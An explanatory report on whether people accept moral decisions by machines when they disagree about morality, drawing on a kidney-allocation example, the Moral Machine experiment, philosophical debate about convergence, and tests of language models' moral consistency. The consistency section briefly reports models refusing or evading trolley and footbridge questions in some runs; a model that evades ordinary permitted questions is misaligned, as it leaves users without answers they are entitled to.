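# Public acceptance of moral decisions made by machines when people disagree about morality

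## What does it mean for a machine's moral decision to be accepted?

Computer systems now take part in many decisions that depend on moral judgment as well as facts. They help match donor organs to patients, and chatbots answer people who want to know whether they have treated a friend fairly. The people affected by such decisions often disagree about morality, and some would still disagree if they all had the same facts. Psychologists and political scientists study whether these people approve of the machine, use it, or go along with what it decides. Philosophers ask whether anyone has good reason to do so. The word "acceptable" covers both questions, which makes them easy to confuse.

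### One kidney, two patients

A hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. Patient A is 35, has waited one year, and would probably live 20 years longer with the transplant. Patient B is 60, has waited six years, and would probably live 10 years longer. A computer system scores each patient by adding the years of life the transplant would provide to the years the patient has waited multiplied by a weight, w. A therefore scores 20 + w and B scores 10 + 6w, so the kidney goes to A if w is below 2 and to B if w is above 2. Doctors can estimate how many years each patient would gain, but no medical test can determine w, because it represents how much a year of waiting ought to count compared with a year of life. This case is imaginary and real formulas are far more complicated, but they raise the same problem.

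The system might only advise, giving a ranking to a surgeon who then chooses, or it might decide, assigning the kidney itself. When it advises, the surgeon can reject the ranking and is responsible for the result. But if the surgeon has followed the ranking five hundred times and must justify any departure in writing, the system is in effect deciding. Advice and decision can be similarly hard to separate in everyday chatbot use. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the chatbot Claude, let outside researchers analyse its usage data, and a Stanford University group found that in over half of conversations people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, though, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted Claude's output before using it. How much they decided for themselves depends on how closely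 they examined that output.

Choosing w is also a different act from applying it to A and B. Whoever chooses the weight decides for every later pair of patients too, including people who are not yet ill, without looking at any of them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how these jobs are divided in the United States, where a national body called the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps the registry and designs the allocation policy, and computer systems help with the matching. Doctors seem comfortable with some division like this. In earlier research that the paper cites, kidney specialists gave priority to patients' health and preferred to leave the societal questions to policymakers.

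A machine could apply a rule or help set it. A system that computes scores from a fixed w only applies a rule. But researchers have also proposed learning the rule from the public by showing people pairs of imaginary patients, asking who should get the kidney, and fitting a model to the answers. A system built that way has helped set the standard, even if a surgeon signs off every transplant. B can therefore object that the system has B's waiting time wrong, which a correction to the file would settle, or that waiting should count for more, which is an objection to the rule that no correction to the file can settle.

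### Acceptance, legitimacy and authority

Suppose the machine gives the kidney to patient A instead of patient B. Both are decision subjects, people whom the decision affects in a morally significant way. B's acceptance is the hard test, because A is unlikely to object and A's contentment proves little.

Acceptance here means that people actually approve of a decision-maker, use it, or go along with its decision. The same person can be accepting in some ways and reluctant in others. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for it, and 17 urged caution and significant human oversight, so at least ten people held both views. Interviews with 20 volunteers from an online panel cannot show how common that mixture is, but they do show that even one person may have no single answer to whether they accept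 a machine's decisions.

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has a right to decide, which social scientists can measure with a questionnaire. Legitimacy is actually having that right, whether or not people think so, and a questionnaire can't establish it. Acceptance, perceived legitimacy and legitimacy can each occur without the other two. For example, a patient may accept a hospital software's ranking of who gets treated first because no other hospital is within reach, while correctly thinking that nobody gave the software the right to rank patients. Another patient's family may believe that a public body approved the ranking formula, when a contractor chose its weighting and told no one. If they fight the decision anyway because their father's life is at stake, they perceive a legitimacy that doesn't exist and still refuse to accept the result. Finally, a national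 body with a proper legal mandate may set the weighting after open hearings, which on many accounts would give it the right to decide, but patients may still deny that right and surgeons may work around the ranking.

Having the right to decide is different again from deciding well. Courts and parliaments make mistakes without losing their standing each time.

B's acquiescence is especially weak evidence of legitimacy if B could not have found out what w was, because people can go along with a rule they would reject if they saw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes this as the usual position of people subject to automated decisions, who often cannot know how the system reached its output. If the system uses machine learning (finding patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote), even an expert may not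 know.

Authority also comes in two forms. A source has epistemic authority when its judgement that something is true gives others good reason to believe it. If the system has predicted survival after transplant more accurately than the hospital's doctors for ten years, its estimate of 20 years for A is a good reason to believe that A would gain about 20 years. Perhaps a machine could also have epistemic authority on moral questions, so that its setting w at 1 would be a reason to think 1 is about right. That is much harder to show, because moral judgements can't be checked against a later event, as a prediction of a patient's survival can.

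Practical authority is the ability to give others a duty to comply, even when they disagree with the decision. For example, a football player sent off by the referee must leave the field, even if the player saw the incident better. Knowing more does not by itself give someone this authority. A retired surgeon with superb judgement and no role at the hospital could give its staff excellent reasons to believe that B should have the kidney, but could not oblige anyone to hand it over. So even if the machine were proven to judge moral questions better than people do, B could still ask why B must obey it. Philosophers have proposed several answers, which the later section on authority discusses.

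Surveys tend to measure only part of acceptance. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) asked 695 Americans, among other things, how far they agreed that chatbots are "trusted authorities" for moral advice. Agreement shows that a respondent believes chatbots have epistemic authority, but not whether chatbots deserve that trust or whether anyone would be obliged to comply with them.

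### Two ways of judging, and a machine that answers in words

A utilitarian judgement favours the option with the best total outcome for everyone affected, counting each person's welfare equally. A simple utilitarian would set w at zero and give the kidney to A, because 20 added years are better than 10. A more careful utilitarian might give waiting some weight, for example if patients who saw no reward for waiting lost faith in the list and stopped joining it. B's six years of waiting would then count only because of those consequences.

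A rule-based (deontological) judgement starts from duties and rights, which require some acts and forbid others even when violating them would produce a better total. Someone who judges this way might say that the hospital owes the kidney to B, who joined the queue first, or that ranking patients by the years they have left treats an older person's life as worth less. Another might say that A and B have equal claims and that the hospital should toss a coin. Rule-based views disagree with one another as well as with utilitarianism, and some are hard to express in a formula that adds up points.

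Much of the research on machine morality uses sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a modern equivalent in which a self-driving car cannot brake in time and must either hit five people or swerve into one. Researchers like these cases because utilitarian and rule-based judgements can give different answers. The kidney case is not a sacrificial dilemma, because there is one organ too few and nobody harms B to save A. It would become one if a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for the organs. Findings about trolleys may therefore apply poorly to waiting lists, where most people accept that someone must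 go without and disagree about who.

People seldom apply one moral theory to every case, and some designers have tried to copy this mixture. The same encyclopedia describes MoralDM, a system by Dehghani and colleagues that applies utilitarian reasoning until a case involves a "sacred value", then switches to a deontological mode in which consequences matter less. Its designers tested it by comparing its decisions with those of the majority in psychological studies. The encyclopedia criticizes this test for treating the majority's view as correct, when it only describes how people judge. That objection seems right, and it applies well beyond MoralDM. A machine that matches majority opinion is more likely to be accepted, but B, who may be in the minority, can't learn from that match who ought to get the kidney.

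Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text and that answer in ordinary language. Unlike the hospital's scoring system, a language model has no line of code that contains w. Any weight it gives to waiting comes from the text it learned from and from later training in which developers favoured some answers over others. The practical way to discover that weight is to give the model cases to decide. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models pairs of patients from earlier studies with human participants, repeated the same prompts many times, and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the human participants' answers. In some trials the models could also choose an indecisive option such as a coin toss.

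The question has become practical mainly because of language models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in about 6% of them, some 38,000, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these. Ethics was one of five topics sharing the rest, so openly ethical questions are a small part of the conversations, though a question such as whether to forgive a sister would probably count under relationships. The sample also covers only Claude's users, who are not a cross-section of the public.

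What people ask chatbots for may matter more than how often they ask. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) sorted tens of thousands of messages to chatbots by whether the person wanted a verdict ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?") or material for reaching their own. When people wanted a situation interpreted or a moral judgement made, over 90% of requests were for a verdict, compared with about 45% when they were choosing what to do. People apparently delegate interpretation and moral judgement to chatbots more than they delegate the choice of what to do.

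### The case for a machine, and the difficulty

A serious argument for letting a machine judge is that it would treat A and B the same as any other pair with the same numbers, whether on a Monday morning or at the end of a night shift. Human judges cannot promise that. Of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed, 4 changed their opinions during the discussion and 6 expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements. Some of this is a normal part of thinking, and is to their credit. Still, a patient would not want the kidney to depend on whether the discussion ended before or after someone changed their mind.

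The software does not tire and has no personal stake in which patient gets the organ. It could learn from the records of more transplants than a surgeon sees in a career, and from more moral argument than an ethics committee could read. If it uses a written formula, the hospital can inspect the formula and correct any fault it finds for everyone at once, which is much faster than correcting the habits of forty doctors.

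Parts of this argument depend on factual claims that may be false. A machine with no stake in the outcome can still be biased, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists automated systems that favoured one sex in hiring or one race in judging creditworthiness. The firm that sells the software certainly has a stake. Whether machines learn consistent moral judgements is also a question for evidence, which this report discusses later. But suppose that all these claims are true.

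The system runs without error with the weight w set at 1. A scores 21, B scores 16, and A gets the kidney. B doesn't allege favouritism or carelessness, and has no grounds to. B thinks that w should be 3, which would have given B 28 points and A 23. Replying that the system uses a weight of 1 for everybody doesn't address that objection. Applying a standard evenly reassures people who already share it, or who care more about even treatment than about which standard is used, but others may not care that it is applied evenly.

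Consistency can also leave the losing side worse off. If half of the hospital's surgeons judge by a weight of 1 and half by a weight of 3, and chance determines who is on duty, patients in B's position get the kidney about half the time. If the consistent system replaces the surgeons, those patients never get it. This is fairer in one respect, because the outcome no longer depends on who is on duty. But everyone who thinks waiting should count for more has lost all future cases of this kind in a single decision, so they are unlikely to welcome the consistency.

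How common people like B are depends on how much people really disagree about the standard. The 20 interviewees gave different weights to the same features of a patient, and 10 of them used cut-offs or other non-linear rules, so no single number like w would capture their judgement. In another study that Keswani and colleagues cite, ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. Some of these differences may come from missing information or hasty thinking, and better reasoning might remove them. If most do, B and the system could eventually agree.

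## How deep is human moral disagreement, and could better reasoning end it?

B thinks the weight on waiting time should be 3, and the system uses 1. Whether B and the system's designers could be argued into agreement depends on why they differ. B might believe that long waits do more medical damage than they do, and hospital records could correct that. B also stands to gain from a weight of 3, and might choose a lower one if B didn't know which patient B would be. Or both sides may want the kidney to go to whoever "needs" it most, but B means the patient who has suffered longest, while the designers mean the patient who would gain most. Noticing that difference would resolve part of the disagreement.

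Suppose they now accept the same facts, B judges as impartially as a stranger would, and everyone uses "need" in the same sense. B could still hold that a year of waiting should count for as much as three years of life, and that disagreement would be about basic values. Reasoning sometimes changes basic values too, for instance when people notice that two of their own principles conflict, but it won't necessarily move two people towards each other. Better information and reasoning should clearly reduce disagreements that rest on facts, self-interest or unclear concepts, but they may not reduce disagreements about basic values.

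Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, gives an example in which self-interest plays no part. Emma thinks that people with means have a strong obligation to help those in need, so she and Fred should give their holiday money to charity. Fred thinks there is no such obligation. Both would love to go on holiday, but want to go only if it is morally permissible. Since they already want the same things, a compromise between their wishes would not resolve the disagreement. Robinson's definition of moral disagreement assumes that one of them is right, which some philosophers deny.

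### The Moral Machine

The largest dataset on what people disagree about comes from a website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions that 2.3 million visitors made there between June 2016 and December 2017. Each visitor saw drawings of a self-driving car that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable, and a session contained 13 such choices.

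The groups had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. The website varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether saving them required the car to swerve. Because it varied several factors at once, the researchers could estimate how much each affected a character's chance of being spared.

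Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be saved than old ones, which means that in a choice between a young group and an old one, visitors saved the young about three times in four. Other features, such as children crossing illegally, explain some of the remaining quarter, but the figure is consistent with many people not favouring the young at all.

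Awad and colleagues also compared the 492,921 visitors who filled in a questionnaire by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These characteristics made little difference, and none of them divided people into groups with opposite preferences, such as conservatives against progressives. This does not show that individuals agree, because two conservatives may still differ from each other as much as either differs from a progressive.

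Countries differed more. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their average preferences, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combined Latin America with France and some places under French influence. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets, and stronger preferences for saving women and fit people. All three clusters had about the same moderate preference for saving people who were crossing legally.

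Most of these are differences in how strong a preference is, and the direction is usually the same. But strength matters when two preferences conflict, as when a child is crossing illegally and an old man legally. A and B, for example, both think that waiting and years of life matter, but they want the kidney to go to different people.

The sample consisted of people who chose to visit the website. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave demographic details, 27% were women, and most were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the American population, the order and direction of nearly all the effects stayed the same. But reweighting can't correct for other traits that draw people to a website about fatal crashes, and the researchers warned policymakers against treating the data as the final word.

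They also admitted that their scenarios were unrealistic, because the car knew for certain who everyone was and who would die. This is a serious weakness for designing a car, but almost an advantage for studying how deep moral disagreement goes, because visitors could not disagree about what would happen and were not in danger themselves. Much of the disagreement that remains must come from differences in values or from hasty answers.

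### What forced choices hide

Visitors who thought a victim's sex should make no difference could not choose that option. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half of them had to choose, for example, between programming cars to kill men or to kill women. The other half could also choose to treat the two groups equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

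The Moral Machine team pointed out in a published reply that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not the third. An equally accurate third option would have been to kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% still chose that option, as did 84.7% for social status, but for lawfulness 53.1% now preferred to save the law-abiding.

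The reply also contained unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users, who had set a slider for each factor, with the middle meaning that the factor shouldn't count. The middle was the most common setting for gender and fitness, but not for age, number of lives or lawfulness. Users had favoured high-status characters in their choices but set the social status slider to treat everyone equally. The sliders started at the website's estimate of each user's preferences, which may have influenced the final settings, but the pattern was similar among users who moved the slider in question.

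"Treat them equally" also leaves the car without an instruction. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore offered 102 people impartial alternatives to favoring one victim that a programmer could use: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial option 90% of the time when the victims differed in gender and 74% when they differed in social status, but only 41% when they differed in age. Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules.

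The objection to forced choices is therefore right about gender and mostly right about status, which people seem to agree a car should ignore. It is less clearly right about age. Support for ignoring age was 77% in Bigman and Gray's first study, 61% in their second, and 41% when Paulo and colleagues spelled out what the car would do. The samples differed and the last one was small, but a machine would still have learned a different public view of age from each study. The Moral Machine team suggested that people may hold fragmented preferences that have not yet settled. If so, some of the apparent disagreement between people is uncertainty within each person, which reflection might reduce.

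Some of the researchers behind the Moral Machine later proposed automating such decisions by aggregating people's responses. *A category mistake benchmarking ethical decisions for AI systems using moral dilemmas* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2022) and *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) both repeat the objection made to MoralDM, that describing people's preferences does not establish what is right. The Moral Machine data still describe how people disagree.

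### Common ground, and where it runs out

Dilemmas exaggerate disagreement, because researchers choose cases that divide people. Anthropologists have also looked for agreement. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) proposed that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting prior possession. They checked this against ethnographic records of 60 societies. *Trust and Cooperation*, a later paper on ethics and game theory, reports that the records almost always mentioned these behaviours and uniformly described them as good.

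This is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit, but it does not cover all of morality. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* notes that the theory neglects disgust and related ideas of purity, on which societies may differ more. The shared values also conflict with one another. If a transplant administrator's brother is on the waiting list, helping kin and dividing fairly require different things, and evidence that both are considered good does not show which should take priority.

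People who share a value can still disagree about what it requires. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … polychrome quilt*, point out that cultures differ in whether they understand fairness as equal shares, shares according to need, reward for effort, or respect for an established hierarchy. Everyone in the hospital may want to divide a scarce resource fairly and still disagree about what w should be.

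Professional philosophers are a useful comparison, because they have spent years on these questions and know one another's arguments. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 of them, and 1,785 completed it. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could endorse more than one moral theory. Consequentialism is the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do.

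| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which moral theory is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Divert a trolley from five people towards one? | Divert 63%, don't divert 13%, other 23% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to save five? | Push 22%, don't push 56%, other 22% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals or animal products? | Both 48%, only animal products 26%, neither 18% |
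| Is capital punishment permissible? | No 75%, yes 18% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes 82%, no 13% |

In the survey of philosophers, no moral theory came close to a majority. Philosophers agree more about some specific issues, including the death penalty and abortion, on which the public in many countries is sharply divided. Some of that agreement may come from who becomes a philosopher. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, the survey covered mainly people who publish in English, and fewer than a quarter of those invited completed it. But people with such similar training might be expected to agree more than the rest of the world does, which makes their division over theory more striking.

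### Does disagreement show that there is nothing to get right?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that moral disagreement counted against the existence of objective values, which would hold whatever anyone thought of them. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he granted that disagreement alone proves little, since historians and biologists also disagree and nobody concludes that their fields contain no facts. But he thought that scientists disagree because they draw conclusions from inadequate evidence, while people disagree about morality because they live in different ways. He argued that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, more than the other way round. On his view, different ways of life explain the differences between moral codes better than distorted perceptions of one set of moral truths would.

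Some of the Moral Machine results suggest that experience shapes moral judgement. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its respondents' choices differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to save high-status characters. Living amid inequality probably doesn't help people see more clearly that a doctor's life matters more than a homeless person's, so experience seems to have shaped this preference.

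Mackie considered the reply that all societies share a few general principles and apply them differently because their circumstances differ. He answered that people usually judge particular acts by an immediate response, without deriving the judgement from a general principle. The work on cooperation has made the reply stronger since Mackie wrote in 1977. But he could also have said that evolution would lead people to value cooperation whether or not it was objectively good, so even universal agreement would not show that there is a moral truth.

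The argument therefore makes objective values less plausible without refuting them. A belief can come from someone's upbringing and still be true. For example, people who grew up with good schools believe more true things about chemistry. Most philosophers seem unpersuaded, as 62% of those in the survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts, and 26% towards anti-realism. But Mackie's argument does give people reason to be less confident in their moral views. If B would have chosen a different weight after growing up elsewhere, B has some reason to doubt that 3 is right, and the designers have the same reason to doubt 1.

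### Would ideal reasoners agree?

Other philosophers hope that disagreement would disappear if people reasoned well enough. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Moral facts of this kind exist only if fully rational people would all want the same things in the same circumstances. Smith thought there was some evidence that they would, because moral argument has often produced agreement. He attributed some stubborn disagreements to people following an authority, such as a religious one, instead of reflecting.

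Derek Parfit stated the conditions more fully in *On What Matters* (2011). He claimed that people would hold similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. Those conditions remove the kinds of disagreement that B and the designers could clear up at the start of this section, so he was in effect predicting that little disagreement would remain. Parfit also argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism (which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject) and consequentialism support the same principles, and he compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

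The survey of philosophers is the closest available test, and its results are mixed. Philosophers agree more about several cases than about theories, as one would expect from Parfit's mountain metaphor. But those who answered in both 2009 and 2020 mostly kept their views, with support for most positions shifting by less than two percentage points. One of the larger shifts was towards refusing to divert the trolley, which is the minority view. Eleven years is a short time, and philosophers may have reasons other than merit for defending positions they have published. No survey can show what would happen under Parfit's conditions, because nobody has met them.

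John Rawls doubted that free societies would ever reach agreement of this kind. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed "burdens of judgement", which are ordinary causes of disagreement among people who are neither stupid nor selfish. The evidence may be complex. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague at the edges, and people weigh values in ways shaped by their different life experiences. There are often good considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value its members hold. The result is reasonable disagreement, which is moral disagreement that persists among informed people who reason carefully and in good faith. Rawls did not conclude that there is no moral truth. He asked what people who disagree in this way can justify to one another, a question discussed in the later section on authority.

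His account fits the evidence better than the hope of convergence does. The cultural clusters look like the effect of life experience on how people weigh values, and the people fighting over w agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Seventy per cent of the philosophers who answered the question thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Computers could lighten some of these burdens. A system that summarized every transplant record would leave doctors with less to disagree about, and one that caught people using "need" in two senses would also help. It is much less clear how a system could stop people from weighing considerations differently, except by persuading everyone to adopt its weights.

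Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, go further than Rawls. They argue that much thinking about how to make AI behave well depends on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree. One example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Geometers can drop Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and still have a consistent geometry, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that an account of AI safety can likewise work without assuming convergence. They would rather treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it.

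They also offer an empirical reason, which is that some disagreements don't seem to go away with more education, information or time to think. This is fair evidence about actual people, though someone who believes moral views would converge under ideal conditions can always reply that conditions were not yet ideal. That reply is little help to a hospital that must allocate a kidney this week. Even if ideal reasoners would agree on a weight, neither B nor the designers are ideal reasoners.

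The authors are less convincing when they reject the distinction between fact and opinion. They argue that norms for judging evidence depend on culture as much as any others, so we should not assume that people will converge on any kind of question. But the earlier contrast still holds: doctors can eventually check a survival prediction, but not a weight of 1. The authors themselves need a similar distinction to separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values.

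### Do people think moral questions have correct answers?

People can believe that a machine gets a moral question right only if they think the question has a right answer. Psychologists have studied this by telling participants that someone disagrees with them and asking whether one of the two must be mistaken. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, used this method with American students, who treated moral statements as more objective than matters of taste or convention, and nearly as objective as factual ones. But their answers varied greatly among moral statements. Most thought there was a correct answer about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, and far fewer thought so about abortion or assisted dying.

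Beebe and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Objectivism in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, found similar patterns in China, Poland and Ecuador. People were more likely to see an answer as objectively true when they held a strong opinion on the issue. Their age and the level of agreement in their society also affected their answers.

These answers are hard to interpret. Someone who says that neither side has to be mistaken may just be polite, or may mean that the question is difficult. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2020) tried to avoid such misunderstandings by explaining the options more carefully and training participants to use them. They found that most answers denied that morality is objective. Either way, ordinary people do not seem to hold one consistent view about morality as a whole.

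Belief in correct moral answers varies between issues, and that variation matters more here than the average. People are most likely to believe a moral question has a correct answer when nearly everyone already agrees on it, and a machine's verdict adds little there. On contested questions, where a machine's help would be most valuable, many people think there is only opinion. Someone who thinks this about the choice between a weight of 1 and a weight of 3 will not believe that a machine has found the right one, however well it reasons, though they might still accept its choice as a fair compromise.

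## Are the moral judgements that machines learn consistent?

B might accept a weight of 1 as a compromise, but presumably only if the next patient gets the same weight. Researchers have tested whether machines are consistent in this way, mostly by asking language models moral questions many times and in many forms. Recent models usually give the same verdict when a question is repeated or lightly reworded. They are less consistent on contested cases, and their verdicts can change depending on who tells the story or how the instructions are arranged. The way these machines learn partly explains these results, and it has changed a great deal in twenty years.

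### How a machine learns to judge

In the mid-2000s the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built MedEthEx, which learned a moral principle from labelled cases. It handled only cases in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. For each training case, ethicists recorded how far each option satisfied or violated three duties (doing good, avoiding harm, and respecting the patient's autonomy) and marked the right option. The program then searched for a rule that picked the marked option in every case. It found, roughly, that the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm the patient or deprive them of a great benefit.

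The Andersons presented GenEth in 2014, and it extended this method to other fields. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan describes its use for assisted driving, where ethicists supplied principles such as staying in lane and preventing imminent harm, and the program extended them to new cases. These systems contained the moral judgements of only a few ethicists. Anyone could read the resulting rule, which is an advantage. But before MedEthEx could judge a new case, a person often had to do the hard part, such as deciding whether a frightened patient's refusal counted as fully autonomous.

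Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in 2021. They took an existing language model and trained it further on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements, most of them about everyday acts. Users could type in an act and receive a verdict such as "it's rude". *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi outperformed general-purpose models such as GPT-4 but inherited biases from its training data, and that its makers recommended combining such models with explicit moral theories. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) cites an analysis that found that Delphi's answers reflected liberal Western principles and put autonomy ahead of community and divinity.

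General-purpose chatbots have since become the machines that people ask for moral judgements. Their developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, so the model picks up the moral judgements of novelists, judges, preachers and people arguing on forums, roughly in proportion to how much of their writing the developer collected. Then people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. This adds the judgements of the raters and of the company that instructs them. Some developers also write principles and use the model to check its own answers against them, a method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. Company staff write most of these principles, though members of the public have sometimes contributed.

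In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) describe an experiment at Google DeepMind in which a small language model wrote eight competing arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and learned from the ones it preferred. No person rated the arguments during this training.

Nobody decides at any of these stages how the model should answer most of the questions that users will later ask. The model instead extrapolates from the judgements it has learned, and only testing can show whether it does so consistently.

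### Four kinds of consistency

| Kind | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question gets the same answer | The hospital submits two files on Monday and the system picks A. It resubmits them unchanged on Tuesday and the system picks B. |
| Rewording | A change of words that leaves the meaning alone leaves the answer alone | A chatbot answers "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" and "no" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" |
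| Like cases | Cases that differ only in irrelevant ways get the same verdict | A patient called John gets priority, and a patient called Mohammed with the same medical file does not. |
| Principles | The machine's verdicts fit the general principles it states | A chatbot answers that age should never count, then picks the younger patient in every pair. |

Checking whether a system gives the same answer when a case is repeated takes no moral judgement. To check whether it treats like cases alike, someone has to decide which differences between cases matter morally. Suppose a system prefers a patient with two children to an otherwise identical patient with none. Whether it has treated like cases differently depends on whether having children is a good reason for priority, and people disagree about that.

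### Asking the same question again

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and picks one partly at random, so even an identical question can get different answers. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording slightly. ChatGPT sometimes gave answers in favour of the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers used three answers of each kind in an experiment, in which the advice swayed people's own judgements. They didn't report how often ChatGPT gave each answer.

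A model that answers one moral dilemma consistently may not answer a similar one consistently. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the same trolley question to two OpenAI models from 2024, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o answered that the user should pull the lever 41.5% of the time and that the user should not 30.7% of the time, and mostly evaded the question in the rest. The other model, o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, answered in favor of pulling the lever 99.2% of the time. But when the question was whether to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never answered "yes", while o1-mini answered "yes" 40.1% of the time and "no" 19.4% of the time, and refused or evaded the question in the rest.

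Newer models are more consistent, at least on yes-or-no questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models available in April 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. Each model answered each scenario three times with its reasoning mode on and three times with it off. The three verdicts differed on 0 to 7 of the scenarios, depending on the model and mode.

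Rating scales leave more room for variation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tested 19 configurations of language models on healthcare cases, asking about each version of a case ten times, with answers on five- or seven-point scales. The median share of answers that matched a model's own most common answer was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six models rate the wrongness of 90 short scenarios five times. On a reliability measure where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.51 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 0.77 (GPT-4). Ratings were most consistent for offences against purity and generally much less consistent for disloyalty and disrespect for authority, on which cultures also differ.

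*Who Gets the Kidney?* found models that were, if anything, too consistent. Each model judged the same 14 pairs of patients 60 times. People who had judged those pairs chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, while eight models did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. The human answers came from many people, though, and each set of machine answers came from one model. One person who answered 60 times might also be very consistent. Still, the figures show that a hospital that replaced a varied group of judges with one model would lose most of the variety in their answers.

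The study's test of indecision is easier to interpret. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people chose it fairly often across the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. After the researchers trained four models on 3,960 human decisions, the models began to choose the coin, but over 60% of their coin flips came where people had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where people had flipped.

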